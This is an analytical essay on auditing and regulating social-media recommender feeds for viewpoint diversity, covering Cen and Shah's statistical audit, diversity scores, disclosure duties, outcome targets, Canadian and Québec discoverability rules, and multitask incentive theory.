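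### Cen and Shah's audit

A regulator can also check whether a platform treats particular users differently. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2021) presents an audit for rules that require a recommender to behave similarly for two given users. One of its examples is a rule that left-leaning and right-leaning users should get similar medical advice about Covid.

The regulator first chooses pairs of inputs, such as two user profiles that are identical except for their politics. The platform's software then produces a feed for each profile. The profiles can be invented, so the auditor needs no personal data. The auditor also doesn't need to see how the software works, and can repeat the audit after the platform changes the software.

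Next, the auditor summarises each feed by estimating r numbers that describe it, such as its average position on an issue. If θ and θ′ are the two sets of estimates and each feed has m items, the platform fails when:

(θ − θ′)ᵀ I(θ) (θ − θ′) ≥ (2/m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

The left side is the squared difference between the feeds, weighted by the Fisher information, I. The right side is the threshold, which depends on a standard statistical table, χ², and on ε, the risk of failing a pair whose feeds come from the same underlying mix.

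Fisher information measures how much a feed's items reveal about the mix they came from. A handful of articles is enough to estimate the average position if all the articles take nearly the same one, but if positions vary widely, the estimate could be far off, so each article reveals less. If the auditor is estimating only the average and the positions follow a bell curve with known variance σ², the Fisher information per article is 1/σ².

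Cen and Shah care about feeds because they influence decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated. They reason that a profile can affect a user's decisions only through the feed it produces, so if two feeds don't reveal that the profiles differed, the resulting decisions won't either. The auditor's estimates represent the beliefs of the "most gullible user", who believes whatever the feed suggests. If the two feeds would leave even that user with similar beliefs, they should affect more sceptical users less. This limits how differently the two feeds could influence people, but it doesn't measure what anyone believes.

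### Why variety helps a platform pass

More varied feeds pass more easily because variety lowers the Fisher information, even though the formula contains no diversity target. Suppose the regulator compares a supporter of the pension plan with an opponent. Each gets 30 articles, with positions on a scale from −1 (strongly against the plan) to 1 (strongly in favour). The table shows two possible feeds for the supporter. In each case, the opponent's feed has the same positions with the signs reversed.

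| | Mild feed | Strong feed |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly against (−1) | 0 | 10 |
| Mildly against (−0.5) | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral (0) | 6 | 4 |
| Mildly in favour (0.5) | 18 | 0 |
| Strongly in favour (1) | 0 | 16 |
| Average position | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Test result | 1.00 | 0.19 |

In both cases, the supporter's average is 0.2 and the opponent's is −0.2, so the squared difference is 0.16. The test divides this by the variance and compares the result with a threshold, which is (2/30) × 3.84 = 0.26 for a false-alarm risk of 5%. The platform therefore fails with the mild feeds and passes with the strong ones, although the averages are equally far apart.

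Cen and Shah see this as a way to align the interests of platforms and regulators. They prove that a platform can pass the audit without losing profit if, for example, its profit depends on a feed's average position and not on its spread. In practice, users who skip opposing articles would make a wider spread less profitable.

The supporter in the example sees ten opposing articles instead of six, but no longer sees any mild ones. The test therefore rewards two camps with little in between, much as average distance does. The extra leeway also shrinks as the auditor collects more articles. With 300 articles per feed, the threshold falls to 0.026, and the strong feeds would fail too.

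The audit checks for equal treatment rather than variety, so a platform could also pass by giving both readers the same thirty articles in favour of the plan. The difference between their feeds would be zero, and neither would see an opposing view.

Cen and Shah's guarantee assumes that the items in a feed are drawn independently from the same mix, and it holds exactly only as the number of items grows without limit. Real recommenders break the independence assumption whenever they remove duplicates or space similar items apart. Like average distance, the test does not account for the order of items. Cen and Shah ran no experiments on real platforms.

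False alarms also accumulate. If the auditor tests 20 pairs with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, and one failure is enough to fail the platform, a fully compliant platform has a 64% chance of failing. The auditor can lower the risk per pair or allow a few failures, but would then miss more real differences.

The choice of pairs determines what the audit can find. If the regulator compares only supporters and opponents of the pension plan, it won't notice if builders and office workers get different news about it. Somebody has to decide which differences between users matter, and on which subjects the platform must treat those users alike. This decision carries less power than listing the acceptable viewpoints, but it is still political.

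### Comparing a feed with the user's own baseline

*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) describes a version of the audit that examines one user at a time instead of pairs. The auditor compares each user's personalised feed with a baseline feed for the same user, such as the newest posts from accounts she follows. The two feeds must be hard to tell apart. Cen and colleagues argue that this approach is compatible with the First Amendment because the standard differs from user to user and no official defines good content.

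Cen and colleagues simulated feeds of 30 items with a false-alarm risk of 1%. Feeds that stayed fairly close to the baseline usually passed, and making a feed slightly more varied than the baseline could raise its chance of passing. They conclude that platforms would have a reason to add variety, even for a user who has only shown interest in conspiracy theories.

That conclusion depends on a varied baseline. In the 2023 test, the auditor calculates the result twice, once with each feed's Fisher information, and the platform must pass both times. Suppose a reader follows only accounts that back the pension plan, so her baseline has an average position of 0.8 and a variance of 0.04. The platform takes a similar feed and replaces one of its 30 articles with a strong argument against the plan, at −0.8. The average falls only to about 0.75, but the variance triples to 0.12. If the auditor models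 positions as a bell curve, the result using the baseline's Fisher information is about 2.1, well above the threshold of 0.61, so the platform would fail.

Cen and colleagues accept that their audit would let a recommender keep showing conspiracy theories to a user who enjoys them, and they recommend combining it with other rules. The audit's baseline also may not reflect the user's own choices, because a recommender can influence which accounts people follow, as it did in Gauthier's trial on X.

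The 2023 paper does not specify which user profiles the auditor should test. Theory shows that a platform can mislead audits it can anticipate, and Cen and colleagues note that a platform can check in advance whether it will pass for a given set of profiles. A regulator that relies on invented profiles therefore also needs a random sample of the feeds real users received.

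## Which kinds of rule are hardest to satisfy in letter only?

An audit can only establish whether a platform did what a rule required, so a clean result is worth no more than the rule. Take again the platform that fills a user's ten slots with political videos from one camp. It predicts 0.20 likes for each of those videos, 0.17 for a cooking video and 0.04 for a video from the other camp. A regulator who wants this user to come across the other camp's arguments could choose among at least seven kinds of rule:

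| Rule | Cheapest way to comply | What the regulator must know | Main cost to users and speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum diversity score | Add three cooking videos | A formula and a set of categories | A few unwanted videos |
| The same score, weighted by attention | Put two cooking videos near the top | How attention falls down the feed | Unwanted videos in the best places |
| Several scores, with caps on repetition | Show the opposing videos that reduce engagement least | Which loopholes matter, and each video's viewpoint | Officials define the camps |
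| Duty to assess and document | Write a long report | Enough about the platform to challenge the report | Little, but users may gain little |
| Target for a measured outcome, such as a survey result | Influence who answers the survey, and when | What would have happened without the feed | Platforms gain a reason to steer attitudes |
| Open standard, judged case by case | Avoid politics, or add a token opponent | What the standard is for, and what users saw | Uncertainty, and power for officials |
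| Choice among competing ranking services | List the rivals in a menu that few people open | How outsiders can rank posts without endangering privacy | Little, but narrow feeds remain for people who want them |

### Scores, weights and caps

Requiring an attention-weighted topic score of at least 0.4 stops the platform from hiding new videos at the bottom, but doesn't affect what they are about. If attention is proportional to 1/rank, cooking videos in second and third place get 28% of it, which gives a weighted score of 0.41. The platform can therefore meet the stricter rule with two cooking videos instead of three.

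Suppose the regulator scores only political videos, by camp, and exempts feeds without any. Replacing all ten videos with cooking videos would reduce predicted likes by 15%, if the user didn't tire of cooking, while adding three videos from the other camp would reduce them by 24%. A viewpoint score could therefore lead the platform to remove politics from the feed, and the user would no longer see the political arguments she saw before, or any new ones. The regulator could also require a minimum amount of political content, but that would force politics on people who only want to watch football.

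With enough such rules, the platform has to show opposing videos near the top. It might still show the same few to everyone, much as French radio stations filled their quota with ten songs. Capping each video's share of the opposing slots would help, and France's cap on its ten most-played songs is the best evidence that such caps work. But the French regulator only had to count song titles, whereas a regulator of video recommendations would need viewpoint labels, which software often gets wrong.

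Bernstein and colleagues warn that uncritically maximizing one arbitrary measure of diversity can fragment and polarize the supply of news. That is a reason for regulators to set modest minimums on several measures instead of a high target on one.

### Publishing figures without a pass mark

A regulator can also measure diversity without setting a minimum. Farchy and M'Barki (2024) propose this in *Measuring cultural diversity* for music and video streaming, where they think quotas are out of date. They point out that governments publish inflation and unemployment rates but no diversity rate, so nobody can tell whether a quota has made culture more diverse.

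Farchy and M'Barki propose that the regulator first choose a sample, then a criterion such as language or genre, and then whether to measure variety, balance or disparity. For Spotify, the regulator could count the languages among the 100 most-played tracks, or measure the share of independent companies in the most-followed playlists. They recommend sampling what users readily see, such as home pages, instead of the whole catalogue. For personalised services, they suggest comparing what a user's screen shows before and after personalisation. Either the services or a public observatory would publish the results regularly.

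The platform in the example could comply by reporting that 0% of its political videos came from the other camp, without changing what it recommends. Only bad publicity would push it to improve.

Readers could also misinterpret the figures. Farchy and M'Barki's list of indicators includes the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squared percentage shares, and a result above 2,000 counts as highly concentrated. A feed split evenly between two political camps scores 50² + 50² = 5,000, so a journalist who applied the usual threshold would report this balanced feed as highly concentrated.

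### Better documents and year-long experiments

A platform can meet a duty to assess and document mainly by writing documents, which is a weakness of both the EU's risk duties and the Chinese checklist. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has tried to specify documents that would be harder to fill with generalities. Its *Better Feeds*, written by a group of researchers and industry experts, proposes that platforms publish the data their recommenders use, the weight of each factor, and the metrics by which they judge the teams that design the recommenders.

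The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), in a version for European policymakers, suggests treating specific inputs and weights as the "main parameters" that the DSA already requires platforms to explain. The first DSA audits found that platforms interpreted the definitions very differently. According to the institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025), none of the disclosures at that time described all the relevant data sources or how the company evaluated each recommender's success.

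Publishing a recommender system's weights wouldn't reveal a one-sided feed, but the metrics used to reward staff may be more informative. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* finds that many companies tie employees' rewards closely to engagement. If the engineers who must diversify the feed get bonuses for viewing time, a regulator can expect them to add popular content, such as cooking videos, rather than opposing views.

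The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to serve "long-term user value", meaning what people want from a service when they think about it, not what they click on impulse. Its *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats the preferences users state through settings as the best evidence of this, but acknowledges that only a fraction of users adopt such controls. Platforms can otherwise use surveys, predictions based on surveys, or the accounts people choose to follow. If many users regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control, its design is probably failing them.

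To test for this, platforms would run "holdout" experiments, in which a group of users gets none of the year's design changes. Suppose that after twelve months, 30% of the holdout group regret the time they spend on the platform, compared with 35% of everyone else. Then the year's changes have probably made the service worse, even if each one raised engagement in a two-week test. Platforms would have to publish the results, and independent auditors would check them.

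Such experiments are feasible. When Twitter introduced machine learning to its home timeline in 2016, it excluded a random 1% of users as a holdout group. But the institute reports that most platforms run no holdout for longer than a business quarter, and that large holdouts are expensive for small services.

A holdout also measures only the effects of changes made during the experiment. If the feed was one-sided at the beginning of the year, both groups will still have one-sided feeds at the end and the experiment will show no difference. The platform could make its changes look better by leaving bugs in the holdout group's version, so auditors would have to check what that group received. Even an accurate result might not favour diversity, because a football fan may want mostly football after careful thought. This approach fits the liberal model of democracy much better than the deliberative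 one.

### Targets for measured outcomes

Regulators could set targets for a feed's effects instead of regulating the feed itself. Stray (2022), in *Three Challenges for Recommender Regulation*, says they would have to standardise which effects to measure, how to measure them, how to establish that the platform caused them, how to separate the algorithm's effects from users' own behaviour, and what level counts as bad. They would have to do this separately for social media, news, music and shopping. Stray notes that one engineering standard on AI and well-being contains 1,000 metrics. A company free to choose among those could surely find one that had improved.

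The hardest part is showing that the feed caused the result. Suppose 55% of the platform's users can state the main argument against the pension plan. They may have learned it from television or colleagues instead. The regulator needs a baseline for comparison, but Stray argues that no feed is neutral. People can flood a chronological feed with repeated posts, and a chronological version of Spotify would make little sense. He thinks outside researchers working with platforms are probably the only reliable source of causal evidence. He also doubts that publishing code or parameters will help much, and would prefer data on what users saw and did. He is more sceptical of publishing code or parameters than the Knight-Georgetown Institute is, and he seems right in the case of a one-sided feed.

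Surveys are easy to bias. Suppose 40% of users regret their time on the platform. If 10% of contented users answer a pop-up survey but only 5% of regretful ones do, the platform will measure regret at 25%. It could create that gap in response rates by asking people at the end of enjoyable sessions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests surveys by outsiders as a check, though outsiders also struggle to keep people answering. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to the first survey in their six-month trial and 3,739 to the last, although they found no significant difference between the people who dropped out and those who stayed.

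Different target outcomes can favour different feeds. In the same trial, the ranker that added varied news would have met a polarization target but missed a satisfaction target. The ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones would have met the polarization target without significantly worsening users' experience. A platform that had to meet both targets would therefore choose the second ranker, which does nothing to diversify viewpoints.

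Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment on the social network Bluesky in the eight weeks around the 2024 American election. A feed that mixed more and less extreme posts showed people less contentious material than engagement-based ranking did, and they still enjoyed the platform. But a feed could vary how extreme its posts are while taking them all from one political camp.

Platforms would probably argue that the right outcome to target is whether people keep coming back. Stray partly agrees in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, saying that someone who returns for months or years is probably getting something out of the product. But a target based on return visits would only require what platforms already try to do. A target for lower polarization would give a company a legal reason to change how its users feel about politics, by whatever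 method worked, in a direction chosen by officials.

### Canada and Québec

Canada has gone furthest towards regulating recommenders by outcome, though its aim is to support national culture rather than a range of political viewpoints. The Government of Canada's *Broadcasting Act* (1991) lets the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, make streaming services promote Canadian programmes, but forbids it from requiring a specific algorithm or source code.

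The CRTC's *The Path Forward* (May 2026) defined content as discoverable if it is available and visible to audiences, including people who aren't looking for it. The CRTC decided that standard metrics and targets would be premature, because no accepted method exists for measuring visibility across services. Instead, each service will measure its current performance and make its own commitments, which will become conditions of its operation. If a service's efforts don't work, the CRTC may change its conditions. The first review of the whole system is due after three years of measurement.

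A service could comply in letter only by putting Canadian works in a row at the bottom of the home page. Under the policy, services should not confine the works to such "Canada-specific silos", but should also include them in general categories and recommendations. This is more demanding than the EU's duty of prominence.

Some of the suggested measures could still mislead, such as the click-through rate, which is the share of appearances that lead to a click. Suppose a service shows Canadian films a million times and gets 20,000 clicks, a rate of 2%. It then shows them only 100,000 times, to people who already love them, and gets 10,000 clicks. The rate has risen to 10%, but the number of clicks has halved. The CRTC also suggests counting appearances and viewing, which would expose this trick if services had to report all three.

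These commitments are still untested. In August 2026, the CRTC said it would go ahead with the rules even though they had helped to end trade talks with the United States, but it had not set dates for the next proceedings (Karadeglija, 2026, *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*). In October, the government was still preparing a policy direction to the CRTC (Legree, 2026, *Liberal MPs promise streamers will still have to fund Cancon*).

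A Québec law passed in December 2025, the *Loi affirmant la souveraineté culturelle du Québec* (Éditeur officiel du Québec, 2025), lets the government set the amount or share of French-language works that a service must offer and require the service to recommend them. A service can instead agree to alternative measures for up to four years, if these serve the law's aims at least as well and the government approves.

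Bill 109 doesn't provide a common measure of success for comparing a quota with its substitute. Services must give the minister figures on the presence, discoverability and consumption of French-language works. The minister must publish a report at least every three years, but the public has no right to see the documents containing the services' figures, so outsiders would struggle to check whether a substitute was equivalent. Blakes' *Bill 109 Passes*, a law firm summary, adds that later regulations will set the quotas, and that the law may face a constitutional challenge because broadcasting is a federal matter.

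### Open standards and competing services

Under an open standard, such as a duty to show people the main arguments against their side, a regulator could reject an opposing video ranked tenth in the recommendations as a token. Arcom's order against CNews and the Dutch ruling against Meta are the best evidence that officials and judges can recognize when a company follows a rule in letter only.

Judging a personalised feed this way would take more work than judging a television channel, but it may still be feasible. If the approximately 11,800 political items in a sample of 235 users' feeds were one-minute videos, they would last about 197 hours, compared with the 168 hours of CNews programmes that Arcom examined.

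An open standard is harder to game than an exact rule, but it gives officials discretion to decide how much is enough. With an exact rule, a company can check its compliance in advance, a small company can comply without many lawyers, and a court can easily tell when an official has treated a critic unfairly. But a company can also use an exact rule to work out the least it must do to pass. Under an open standard, a platform that fears a large fine might show more opposing videos than anyone intended, or stop recommending politics. Publishing reasons and allowing appeals would limit abuse of this discretion, though the regulator would still have it.

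Competing ranking services would take the decision away from officials. Some already exist, such as Graze Social, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes as letting people build and share feeds for Bluesky. In 2023, the video site Dailymotion introduced a home feed that can add videos expressing a strong or different opinion on a subject the user likes. If the platform had to admit outside services, the user in the example could choose one that worked like Dailymotion's feed.

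A regulator would have to decide which data the services get, who protects users' privacy and which feed is the default, but it wouldn't have to classify opinions. The platform could comply in letter only by giving its rivals slow or incomplete data. Even if the services got good data, few people might switch to them, and many who did would presumably choose whichever gave them more of what they like. This rule is hard to game because it sets no score, but it would probably also produce the least viewpoint diversity.

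### When a weaker incentive works better

Economic research gives regulators a reason to use diversity scores cautiously, even when the scores measure something worthwhile. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity, because that doesn't raise their pay, and a fixed salary can then produce better teaching than a bonus.

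A platform's engineers face a similar choice. They can add topics, which the regulator measures, or look for opposing videos that users will actually watch, which it can't measure well. In a simple version of the model, where the cost of each task rises with the square of the effort, the best incentive for the measured task is:

s = v₁ − k(v₂ − m)

Here v₁ is the value to society of a little more measured work, v₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and m is the platform's existing reason to do the unmeasured work. The number k, from 0 to 1, measures how much harder each task makes the other, for example because both need the same ten slots.

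Suppose v₁ is 2, v₂ is 5 and m is 1. If the tasks don't compete, k is 0 and the best incentive is 2, the full value of the measured work. The best incentive falls to 1 if k is 0.25 and to 0 if k is 0.5, at which point the regulator does best by not rewarding topic variety.

The argument assumes that the platform already does some unmeasured work that a topic score could displace. If the platform has no reason to look for good opposing videos and shows none, m is 0 and the full incentive of 2 does no harm, although it still won't produce any opposing videos. A public broadcaster whose editors already care about viewpoints has much more to lose from a crude topic quota than a video app run only to maximize viewing time.

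Holmström and Milgrom also showed that an employer can encourage unmeasured work by weakening the rewards for competing work. On a platform, the strongest competing reward is usually for engagement. This is a good argument for the Knight-Georgetown Institute's proposal to publish how companies judge their recommender teams. If a regulator could persuade a platform to stop paying engineers for every extra minute of viewing, those engineers would lose less by giving a recommendation slot to the other camp.

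For the same reason, a regulator could use a low viewpoint score to decide which feeds to inspect, without treating a high score as proof of compliance. The platform would still have some reason to raise its score, but raising it with cooking videos or mislabelled articles wouldn't protect the platform if inspectors looked at the feed.
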